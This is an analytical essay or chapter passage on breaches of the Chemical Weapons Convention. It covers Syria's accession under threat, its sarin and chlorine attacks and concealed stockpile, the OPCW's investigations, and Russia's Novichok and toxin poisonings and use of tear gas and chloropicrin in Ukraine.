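Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and Syria broke it while they were at work on its territory. Syria had refused to join for twenty years, largely on the ground that the wider order was unfair, and joined in 2013 only when American air strikes seemed close. Its forces then attacked Syrian towns with chlorine and sarin, a nerve agent, while its government assured the OPCW that it had given up all its chemical weapons.

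### Why Syria stayed out

Syria's complaint was about Israel, which has never joined the NPT and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though few governments doubt that it has them. Syria had accepted the NPT's ban in 1969. Its diplomats, like Egypt's, said their country would renounce chemical weapons as part of a Middle East zone free of all weapons of mass destruction, and in 2003 Syria proposed a Security Council resolution to create one. In January 2004 President Bashar al-Assad told the *Daily Telegraph* that Syria was entitled to a chemical and biological deterrent, and that it would discuss destroying one only if Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal.

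This was a serious argument about distributive fairness, because joining would have required Syria to give up its most powerful weapon while Israel kept its nuclear arsenal and stayed outside the chemical ban. Syria is the clearest real example of a government that finds an equal treaty unfair because of weapons and states the treaty does not cover.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why Syria had the weapons. Syria got its first chemical arms from Egypt around the time of the 1973 war and built up its own production after Israel shot down much of its air force over Lebanon in 1982. Syria was responding to Israel's conventional strength at least as much as to its nuclear weapons. The government was also willing to break rules it had accepted, since it apparently built a secret nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

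In July 2012, during the civil war, a foreign ministry spokesman publicly acknowledged Syria's chemical weapons and said the country would use them only against outside aggression, never against Syrians. Reports of small chemical attacks on Syrians began within months.

### Ghouta

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 1,400, which was also the US government's estimate. Some other counts were much lower.

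A UN team under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, and it reached the suburbs within a week. The team measured the rockets, took soil and blood samples and interviewed survivors. In September it reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin, but it had no authority to say who had fired them. Syria and Russia blamed rebels, who they said wanted to draw the United States into the war. A UN human rights commission concluded in 2014 that the perpetrators probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile, which made the claim that rebels were responsible hard to defend.

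President Barack Obama had said a year earlier that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". He prepared air strikes and then asked Congress to approve them, with no certainty that it would. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its arsenal instead, and Syria agreed almost at once. Five days later Russia and the United States published a joint plan, and Syria acceded the same day to the convention it had rejected for two decades. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Syria joined to ward off the strikes.

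The terms were harsher than those for an ordinary party. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council ordered Syria to give up its whole arsenal by mid-2014 and admit inspectors to any suspected site. The Security Council endorsed the plan the same day in resolution 2118 and said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply. But any such measure would need another vote, and Russia could veto it.

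### A treaty joined under threat

Of Hurd's three reasons for obeying a rule, only fear of punishment clearly explains Syria's accession. Signing to avoid being bombed is not evidence of belief in the ban, and nothing suggests that Assad's government ever believed in it. Syria's later violations therefore cannot show that the government abandoned a sincere belief under the strain of war. A treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is legally void, but Syria never argued that this applied to its accession, which it always described as its own choice.

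Syria is also an imperfect test of equal terms. The core ban was the same for Syria as for everyone else, but the timetable and inspections were special, and Syria accepted them within days. Someone who thinks legitimacy leads states to comply could reasonably argue that Syria shows what happens when powerful states impose a fair treaty by unfair means.

Syria had insisted for years that it could not disarm while Israel kept nuclear weapons, but then agreed to disarm without any concession from Israel. The demand may always have been a bargaining position, or it may have been sincere and the government dropped it because American missiles were a more urgent danger than Israeli ones. In either case, the perceived unfairness of Israel's arsenal did not decide what Syria did when its leaders thought their survival was at risk.

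The case is most useful for showing how much disarmament a threat and an inspectorate can achieve when belief is absent.

### What Syria declared and what it left out

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients and roughly 1,230 empty munitions. Kimball puts the amount removed from the country at 1,308 metric tons. The last of the declared chemicals left by ship in June 2014, during the civil war, and other countries destroyed the removed chemicals at sea and in their own plants. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. The government had called these weapons its deterrent against Israel, so giving them up was a real loss.

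Inspectors doubted from the start that the declaration was complete. In 2014 the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to check it against samples, interviews and whatever records Syria would provide. The team found traces of nerve agents that Syria's account could not explain, and it could not establish what had happened to munitions that Syrian officials said they had used up or converted. Officials often said the relevant documents no longer existed.

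Syria usually responded to investigators' discoveries by amending its declaration. It had done so 17 times by 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), and 20 times by October 2024, according to Fadel Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a group that documented the government's abuses during the war. The OPCW listed 26 outstanding issues and resolved only seven. According to the OPCW, the other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

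In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had struck a former production site the month before and destroyed two gas cylinders from Douma, the scene of a chemical attack in 2018. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders about 60 kilometres away from that site and had told Syria not to move them. Syria did not answer their requests for an explanation.

Some of the early errors might have been honest, since a state losing control of its territory can lose track of its stores. But honest error cannot explain the sarin dropped in 2017, because a government that had surrendered its stock in 2014 would have had none left. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the Executive Council later used the same reasoning and treated the attacks as proof that the declaration was false.

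No government requested a challenge inspection in Syria, although several said publicly that the country was hiding chemical weapons. Inspectors would have had to travel through a war zone to reach any suspected site.

### Chlorine from 2014

Reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, while ships were still carrying away the declared stockpile. Towns need chlorine to treat water, so a party to the CWC may legally hold it. Syria could therefore hand over its nerve agent ingredients and still have a poison gas to use, with no illegal stockpile for inspectors to find.

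That month the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemicals had been used, but it was not allowed to say who had used them. In May attackers bombed the mission's convoy and briefly held some of its members. The mission then interviewed witnesses and doctors outside the country, and in September it concluded that chlorine had been used "systematically and repeatedly" in three northern villages. Witnesses described helicopters overhead, which pointed to the government because no one else had helicopters.

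That gap led the Security Council to create the joint UN and OPCW inquiry in August 2015. The inquiry compared witness accounts, video, medical records, munition fragments and flight information. In 2016 it concluded that government helicopters had dropped chlorine on Talmenes in 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015. It also found that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas, which makes it harder to dismiss the investigators as biased toward the rebels.

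Syria replied that the witnesses came from areas under terrorist control. Russia called the evidence too thin to justify punishment, and in February 2017 it joined China in vetoing sanctions.

### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in the north-west. The Fact-Finding Mission judged the town too dangerous to visit, so its members went to Turkey, where they attended autopsies and watched doctors take blood from survivors. Laboratories confirmed sarin. The Syrian government gave the mission its own samples from the site, which also contained sarin.

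In October 2017 the joint inquiry held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Its experts concluded that an aerial bomb had made the crater in the road, and it had information placing Syrian military aircraft near the town at the time. The chemical evidence was stronger. Impurities in the sarin matched those in samples the OPCW had kept from the stockpile that Syria surrendered in 2014.

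Syria and Russia gave several conflicting accounts. The Syrian foreign minister said that aircraft had hit a rebel arms depot containing chemicals. Assad told Agence France-Presse that the whole event was a fabrication. Russia's Defence Ministry also said that a Syrian strike had hit a rebel chemical workshop, but placed the strike around midday, hours after the first victims had reached hospital. Russian officials later argued that someone had set off a device on the ground.

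Russia had better arguments about method. The investigators never visited the town, and they took no samples when they visited the air base from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. They also reported that hospital records showed dozens of patients admitted before the attack, which could have been a sign of staging or of bad record-keeping in an emergency. The inquiry considered both explanations and decided that the discrepancy did not outweigh the other evidence, which was a sound judgement given the match with the government's own stockpile.

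### Douma, April 2018

Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. On 7 April 2018 two yellow gas cylinders struck apartment buildings there, and 43 people died. The Fact-Finding Mission arrived in Damascus a week later but did not enter Douma until 21 April, because Syrian and Russian officials said the route was unsafe. It inspected the buildings, took samples and concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that an attacker had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

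Russia and Syria said that rescue workers had staged the scene. Russia took Douma residents and medical staff to The Hague to say that no chemical attack had occurred. After Assad's fall, several of the medics told Agence France-Presse that the security services had coerced them.

Leaked papers showed that two former OPCW inspectors disagreed with the published conclusion. One of them, an engineer, thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. An internal inquiry found that neither man had seen all the evidence, much of which arrived after their involvement ended. The leaks still did the OPCW lasting damage because it had not publicly disclosed the disagreement.

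A new OPCW team with the power to name those responsible re-examined the case and reported in January 2023. It assessed 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and had outside specialists model how the cylinders had damaged the buildings. It also tested the theory that rebels had staged the attack and found no solid evidence for it. The team concluded that at least one air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, had dropped the cylinders.

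Between them, the joint inquiry and this attribution team have blamed the Syrian government for ten attacks made after it joined the convention:

| Attack | Chemical | Who named the government | Year of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | chlorine | joint inquiry | 2016 |
| Sarmin, March 2015 | chlorine | joint inquiry | 2016 |
| Qmenas, March 2015 | chlorine | joint inquiry | 2016 |
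| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | chlorine | attribution team | 2026 |
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | sarin | attribution team | 2020 |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | chlorine | attribution team | 2020 |
| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | sarin | attribution team | 2020 |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | sarin | joint inquiry | 2017 |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | chlorine | attribution team | 2021 |
| Douma, April 2018 | chlorine | attribution team | 2023 |

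The true number is certainly higher, because investigators examined only a fraction of the allegations. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to 2019, nearly all involving chlorine, and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. They used a looser standard of evidence than the official bodies did.

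### What the government gained from gas

Most of these attacks killed few people or none. In the Kafr Zeita attack, for example, a cylinder struck a cave system and injured 35 people, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Conventional bombs killed far more Syrians than gas did, so the number of deaths explains little about why commanders wanted gas.

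Schneider and Lütkefend argue that gas was part of a wider strategy of punishing civilians until rebel districts surrendered. The army had too few soldiers to fight for every street. Gas threatened families sheltering underground from shelling, and showed them that nowhere was safe and that no foreign power would protect them. Within about a day of the attack on Douma, after weeks of bombardment and stalled talks, the remaining rebel group there agreed to leave, as the government wanted. The effect of the gas cannot be separated from that of the other pressures on the group.

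Sarin had a more urgent use in March 2017, when rebels were advancing towards the city of Hama. The attacks on Ltamenah took place close to that front, and one hit the town's hospital. The attribution team thought that only the highest level of the military command could have ordered such operations, but it did not identify who gave the orders.

The need to survive explains the Syrian government's chemical attack of August 2013 better than its attack on Douma in April 2018. In August 2013 the government was fighting for its capital. By April 2018 Russian aircraft had been supporting it for two and a half years, it had retaken most of the large cities, and Douma was surrounded. Assad did not need chlorine to stay in power by then. Chlorine made victory quicker and easier, and the government evidently expected the consequences to be bearable.

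The choice of chemical suggests that officials did weigh the risk of punishment. After Ghouta, investigators confirmed no sarin attack by the government for more than three years. The government used chlorine instead, which was easier to deny and legal to own. The ban changed its methods but not its aims, as one would expect if it feared punishment but felt no obligation to comply.

### Vetoes, air strikes and a new power to name culprits

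Russia protected Syria in the Security Council at each stage. On 24 October 2017 it vetoed an extension of the joint inquiry, arguing that members should first read the Khan Shaykhun findings, which were due two days later. Russia rejected the findings when they appeared and cast two more vetoes in mid-November, the second against a 30-day extension. The vetoes ended the inquiry that month, after it had produced findings damaging to Syria.

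The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites. The Security Council had not approved any of these strikes, and Russia called them aggression.

The strikes may have deterred chemical attacks to some extent. Investigators have not confirmed any government sarin attack after the first strike or any government chemical attack after the second, although the OPCW is still examining an allegation from May 2019. But after Douma the government also had far fewer rebel strongholds left to capture, and less need for gas.

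Britain and its allies also got round the Security Council veto by turning to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of all the parties voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that this went beyond the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's powers. The OPCW then set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which later re-examined the Douma attack. Syria refused to deal with the team.

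The team works to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require. It could not compel testimony or enter the country whose forces it was investigating, and it convicted nobody, but critics still treat the lower standard as a defect. The team was also willing to blame the other side, and attributed one of the seven incidents it has reported on to Islamic State.

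A fairer complaint is that the power covers only Syria. The Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that the 2018 decision does not let OPCW staff set up a similar system for any other party, and that member states would have to decide on one case by case. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that states were still debating the point in November 2025. Similar cases are therefore treated differently, since Syria faced a permanent investigator because enough governments voted for one, and a more powerful violator might never face one.

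The team published its first findings, on Ltamenah, in April 2020. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and kept the weapons used there, to declare everything it still possessed, and to resolve the questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights. It could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but it remained bound by every obligation.

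Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had lost its voting rights before. The suspension came seven years after the first chlorine attacks. Reuters's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic. Al-Bab argued at the time that it had backfired, because Syria cooperated even less afterwards. But Syria had already been cooperating so little that the penalty probably made little difference either way.

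### After Assad

Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Assad in December 2024. The group promised to protect chemical sites and never to use the weapons, a pledge that Britain noted in True's *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council*. Israel bombed suspected chemical sites within days of Assad's fall. Its foreign minister said the aim was to keep the weapons from "the hands of radicals", as Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The strikes may also have destroyed evidence.

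The new government, under Ahmed al-Sharaa, let the inspectors in. They began visiting sites in March 2025 and resumed a continuous presence in October. In January 2026 officials handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents. Former weapons scientists who had told inspectors little under Assad now gave interviews.

The government that followed Assad cooperated with inspectors but did not always have control over the evidence. In August 2025 former officials told the OPCW of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the government to keep the cylinders safe, but they were gone when a team arrived in January 2026. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said a day later that someone had taken them to a scrapyard in December and destroyed them. The government opened an investigation. The inspectors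 lost the evidence, perhaps only through disorder, though the same account would have looked like concealment under Assad.

In March 2026, fighting between Iran and the United States and Israel interrupted the work again by forcing the OPCW's staff to leave Syria. They returned in the spring, and in May they found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records, at several undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. It was the most important discovery since 2014. Abdulghany says there were more than 70 munitions and that the chemicals included ingredients for sarin. Syria has detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, some of them major generals.

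UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told the Security Council that the bombs in the hidden stock were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to a UN record of the briefing. By then Syria's own government was accusing its predecessor, but Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said that the organization had "long ago compromised itself", as UN Geneva reported in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*.

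Abdulghany calls the finds proof that the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. They are close to proof, but Assad's officials might have made some of the weapons after 2013 rather than withheld them in 2013. The captured records may show which. Either would be a grave breach, and in both cases the government was telling the OPCW that it had nothing left.

Syria had long argued that it needed a deterrent against Israel. If Assad had cheated to keep one, one would expect inspectors to find warheads for long-range missiles. So far they have found aerial bombs of a kind that his air force dropped on Syrian towns, and rockets with a range of only a few kilometres. These weapons were suited to the government's war at home, though inspectors could still find other kinds at the many suspected sites they have not visited.

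Al-Sharaa's government is disarming even though it faces the same nuclear-armed neighbour in worse circumstances, since Israel has repeatedly bombed Syria and its forces have entered Syrian territory. This weakens the claim that Syria's position compelled it to keep chemical weapons, though the new rulers have other good reasons to give them up. Abdulghany notes that they want relief from sanctions and money for reconstruction. Many Syrians also remember the attacks as victims, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, has described destroying the weapons as part of justice. Because the government has both practical and moral reasons to disarm, its conduct cannot show how much either matters.

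In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. On 9 July the Executive Council restored its voting rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet all the demands of 2020 first, and 19 of the 26 old issues were still open. But in November 2025 the parties had let the Council consider progress instead, specifying that the exception set no precedent. This was a sensible accommodation, though it meant that the OPCW rewarded a change of government before it had an accurate account of the weapons.

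Destruction began in August with 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Syria's ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, complained that Israeli attacks had repeatedly delayed the work and endangered the teams doing it. He also said Syria was preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons.

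Sabrina Dallafior, who became the OPCW's Director-General in 2026, told the parties on 24 November that inspectors had identified more equipment earlier that month that was apparently for producing or using chemical weapons. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, reports that she and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By late May its teams had visited just over 20 places. Syria says it lacks the money and expertise to finish the job alone. Katoub told Flatoff's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that he doubts anyone will ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

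## Russia's poisonings and its use of chemical agents in Ukraine

Russia, which protected Syria in the Security Council, has also broken the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. Its intelligence services have poisoned individuals with highly toxic chemicals, and its army has used tear gas, and probably a more dangerous agent as well, against Ukrainian soldiers. The poisonings hardly affected Russia's security, though killing one person may matter a great deal to a ruler. Gas grenades, by contrast, bring a small advantage in a war the government badly wants to win.

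### The Salisbury poisoning

Sergei Skripal was a Russian military intelligence officer who spied for Britain. A Russian court convicted him in 2006, and in 2010 Russia pardoned him and sent him to the West in a spy swap. In March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British government chemists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists secretly developed from the 1970s. Both Skripals survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent.

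Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which the organisation's staff collect or check samples at a government's request and send them to independent laboratories. In April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and reported that it was very pure. The purity suggested that skilled chemists had made it but did not show in which country, and the head of Britain's defence laboratory said his staff had not established where it came from.

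The case against Russia rests on other evidence. Police traced the movements of two men who had flown in from Moscow, and investigators identified them as military intelligence officers using false names. The men said on Russian television that they were tourists who had wanted to see the cathedral. An independent inquiry reported in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death, according to Rampling, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The inquiry also concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack (Lawless, 2026, *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*).

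Russia denies any involvement. It had one reasonable complaint about procedure, because Britain gave it little more than a day to explain itself, although the convention allows ten days to answer another government's questions. Although it was the main suspect, Russia then proposed a joint investigation, which the Executive Council rejected by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

Other Russian responses are harder to reconcile with a wish for a fair hearing. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical in the samples. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put that chemical into a control sample to test the laboratories. In the same month, the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its network.

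### Navalny's two poisonings

Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. Doctors in the Russian city of Omsk said they had found no poison. His family and allies got him to Berlin, where a German military laboratory identified a Novichok nerve agent, and French and Swedish laboratories reached the same result. At Germany's request, the OPCW took its own samples, and its laboratories also found a Novichok-type agent.

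The Kremlin denied involvement, and Russia never opened a criminal investigation. Putin said that if the security services had wanted to kill Navalny, they would have finished the job. Journalists led by the investigative group Bellingcat used telephone and travel records to identify a team of security service officers who had followed Navalny for years, some of whom had training in chemistry or medicine. Russia invited OPCW experts to visit, but it could not agree terms with the organisation and they never went.

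Navalny flew home five months after the poisoning, and the authorities arrested him on arrival. He died on 16 February 2024 in an Arctic penal colony, where he was serving a 19-year sentence. Officials said he had felt ill after a walk and died of natural causes.

On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that European laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin carried in the skin of some South American frogs, in samples from his body. It does not occur naturally in Russia. Chemists can also make it, and Lawless reports that European scientists suspect the toxin used in this case was synthetic. The five governments said that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to give it to him. Russian officials dismissed the finding, and Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said she would comment when there were laboratory results and chemical formulas.

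Zakharova's demand was self-serving but not absurd. The five governments announced a conclusion without publishing the data behind it, and outsiders could not check how the samples had reached Europe. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* points out that it is also unclear whether the governments have any evidence beyond the samples, such as intelligence about a secret Russian programme. But a false result would have required laboratories and ministries in several countries to make the same mistake or tell the same lie. If the result is right, there are few suspects, because Navalny was a closely guarded prisoner of the Russian state. Outsiders can inspect less of the evidence for poisoning than they could in 2018 or 2020, but if he was poisoned, the case that the Russian state was responsible is stronger than it was then.

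### Which treaty covers a frog toxin

Russia also objected that the five governments had gone to the wrong organisation. Its representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that toxins, including epibatidine, fall under the Biological Weapons Convention alone. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, so they are hard to assign to just one of the two treaties. The French foreign minister said the killing showed that Putin was prepared to use biological weapons, while Navalny's widow, Yulia Navalnaya, called the poison a chemical weapon.

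The two treaties were designed to overlap. The BWC covers toxins by name, and its parties have agreed at review conferences that using them as weapons violates the convention, although the text does not mention use. The CWC covers any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, made or used for a forbidden purpose. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that any toxic chemical can formally come under the CWC. The treaty's strictest schedule lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, which is hard to reconcile with Tarabrin's argument. In March 2026, Rampling said the OPCW's Director-General had confirmed that the CWC covers epibatidine.

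If other governments had accepted the objection, it would have had a practical effect, because a BWC complaint goes to the Security Council and must include the accusers' evidence. Russia could have studied the evidence and then vetoed the inquiry. Meduza suggests that this may be why the five governments accused Russia of breaking both treaties but acted only under the chemical one.

### What Russia gained from poison

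Skripal had been out of Russian intelligence for years and Russia had already pardoned him, so his survival posed no danger to the country. Navalny was a political threat to the government in 2020, when he had a national network of activists. By 2024 he was in a remote prison, but he still had many supporters and a presidential election was a month away. The British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said the poison showed the Russian state's "overwhelming fear" of political opposition. Even if she is right, that was fear for the government's safety rather than the country's.

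Legitimacy, though, depends on the advantage of using a banned chemical over another method of killing. The state controlled Navalny's cell and could have killed him in many other ways without breaking a weapons treaty. Poison offered a chance of passing the death off as natural. In Salisbury it may also have been meant to warn other defectors, although that would work only if they guessed who was responsible. The government or its security services evidently thought these modest benefits were worth a violation.

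The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon plainly includes a nerve agent used to kill one person. A defender of legitimacy might reply that intelligence officers do not think of murder by poison as chemical warfare. This has some merit, because Soviet security services used poisons for decades before the CWC existed, and public horror of chemical weapons comes from the trenches of the First World War. Russian officials could have sincerely accepted the ban on gas in battle without ever connecting it with their own work. But Russia has never argued that the definition excludes such killings, and instead denies any involvement.

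Russia's failure to declare the Novichok programme suggests that it did not fully accept the ban even when it joined the convention. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, revealed it in the Russian press, and the authorities prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets. When Russia joined the convention in 1997, it declared a very large stockpile, which it later destroyed, but no Novichok agents. The United States assesses that Russia still has an undeclared chemical weapons programme. Public evidence does not establish whether the agents used in the 2018 and 2020 poisonings came from a capability that Russia kept back in 1997 or from one that it rebuilt later.

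### Tear gas on the Ukrainian front

Russian forces use chemicals in Ukraine on a far larger scale, and less secretly, than Russia did in the poisonings. The main one is CS, a common tear gas. The CWC bans the use of riot control agents such as CS in warfare, partly because soldiers under attack cannot immediately tell tear gas from a lethal agent and may retaliate with a more harmful weapon.

All totals for these attacks come from Ukraine. Its government counted more than 10,000 incidents by mid-2025 and more than 12,500 by March 2026. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Reports Over 13,300 Russian Chemical Attacks Since 2022* gives a total of more than 13,300 from the first half of 2026, and Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) gives about 14,000 in November. Ukraine says that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of those cases. In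 December 2024 a Ukrainian officer said that more than 2,000 soldiers had been hospitalized with chemical poisoning since 2022 and at least three had died. Nobody outside Ukraine has checked these totals, and a soldier in a trench can mistake smoke or explosive fumes for gas, so the totals are best read as a sign that the practice is routine.

The OPCW has tested samples from only a few incidents. It made three technical assistance visits at Ukraine's request and reported on them in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) describes the same method for each visit. Ukrainian investigators had collected grenades and soil near the front line. The OPCW team checked the chain of custody (the record of who had held each sample and when), and the Director-General chose two laboratories to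 analyse the samples separately. Both laboratories found CS each time.

The OPCW did not say who had used the grenades, because Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying the chemicals. *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2025) quotes the staff as explaining that their task "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Some accounts obscure this, including one in Kyiv Post that describes the reports as confirming chemicals "used by Russian forces".

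The chain of custody for the physical evidence begins with Ukrainian soldiers and investigators, so Ukraine could in theory have planted the samples. Russia's delegation alleged "discrepancies" in the second report and questioned how the samples were handled. But some of the best evidence against Russia comes from Russian sources. In May 2023 a Kremlin-backed television channel reported that Russian troops had used tear gas grenades, and that December a Russian naval infantry brigade announced on social media that it was dropping gas grenades on Ukrainian positions.

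### The evidence on chloropicrin

Chloropicrin is a choking agent used in the First World War that also has civilian uses, including in farming. The CWC lists it in Schedule 3, so companies may produce it, but no army may use it as a weapon. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using it against Ukrainian troops, and the Kremlin called the charge baseless.

Dutch and German intelligence services made the same accusation in July 2025 and said that Russia was stepping up its use of chemical weapons. The Dutch described the practice as large-scale and systematic and warned that it could become normal. According to the *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (2026), use on this scale needs supply lines, written instructions and official backing throughout the Russian forces in Ukraine. Korczynski blames both the Russian leadership and the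 army's Radiological, Chemical and Biological Defence Troops.

The public evidence that Russia has used chloropicrin is weaker than the evidence that it has used CS. It comes from intelligence services, which have not released their sources, and the OPCW's laboratories found no chloropicrin in the samples from its three visits. Three governments agree that Russia has used it, which adds some weight, but all three support Ukraine and they may have shared information. Russia has probably used chloropicrin, but public evidence cannot show how often, because Ukraine's totals do not separate it from tear gas.

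### Russia's accusations against Ukraine

Russia says that Ukraine is the one using chemical weapons. In February 2025 it circulated a document at the OPCW accusing Ukraine of attacks on Russian soldiers and civilians. In July 2026 it added that Ukrainian forces had fired chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April that year, according to Aleshin's report for Russian state television, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (2026). Russia also accuses Ukraine of blowing up tanks of ammonia and acids, and of producing toxic agents on its own territory.

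Ukraine rejects all of this as disinformation. The OPCW document *Statement by the delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* also answers a Russian complaint about attacks on chemical plants inside Russia. The delegation argues that many of these plants supply the Russian war effort and that the CWC does not regulate conventional strikes on industry. This reading of the CWC is broadly correct, although bombing a plant in order to release its chemicals onto people would be a different case.

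On 7 July 2025 Russia asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit of its own, which could test its claims. The organisation replied the same day and sent questions two weeks later, which Russia took until mid-September to answer. The two sides then had to agree on legal protection for the visiting team, which the OPCW requires before it sends anyone. They were still negotiating in November 2026. Fenin (2026) reports in *Следствие везли* that Moscow now expects the experts in 2027. Some of the delay may be ordinary bureaucracy, but Ukraine managed three visits and three reports in about a year while under attack.

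No independent body has confirmed any of Russia's allegations that Ukraine has used chemical weapons. They could still contain some truth, since drone crews on both sides copy one another's methods. Ukrainian use would not excuse Russia's, because the convention forbids using these weapons even in retaliation.

### Whether such small gains fit the theory

Russian forces generally use the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their shelters and into the open, where conventional weapons can hit them. This can help them capture a trench, but it will not determine the outcome of a war.

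Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that Russian chemical attacks were sporadic in 2023 and increased sharply in 2024, when Russian troops were mostly advancing. Part of the increase probably reflects the spread of small drones and better record-keeping, but the timing still does not suggest that concern for legitimacy restrained Russia until something vital was at risk. If it had, chemical attacks should have peaked in the autumn of 2022, when Russia's position was worst and its army fled from the Kharkiv region and gave up the city of Kherson.

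The theory becomes too easy to defend if one assumes that the Kremlin sees the whole war as a matter of survival, so that anything useful in the war serves a vital interest. Every act in every major war would then count as an exception. The assumption also doesn't explain why a government in such danger would risk diplomatic trouble for so little military benefit.

A better defence is that the restraint varies with the weapon. Police forces around the world use tear gas, and many soldiers have breathed it in training. The rule against using it in war is also one of the less settled parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States used CS, a type of tear gas, heavily in Vietnam, and a presidential order of 1975 still allows its use for some defensive purposes, such as rescuing captives. If the belief that tear gas is wrong in war is weak, a small military advantage may be enough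 to override it. This view is supported by the fact that investigators have found no Russian nerve agent on the battlefield, even though Russian operatives had one in Salisbury.

Belief in the ban is only one possible reason for this restraint. Unlike tear gas, nerve agents would endanger Russia's own troops, might bring Western countries further into the war, and would embarrass China and India, whose trade Russia needs.

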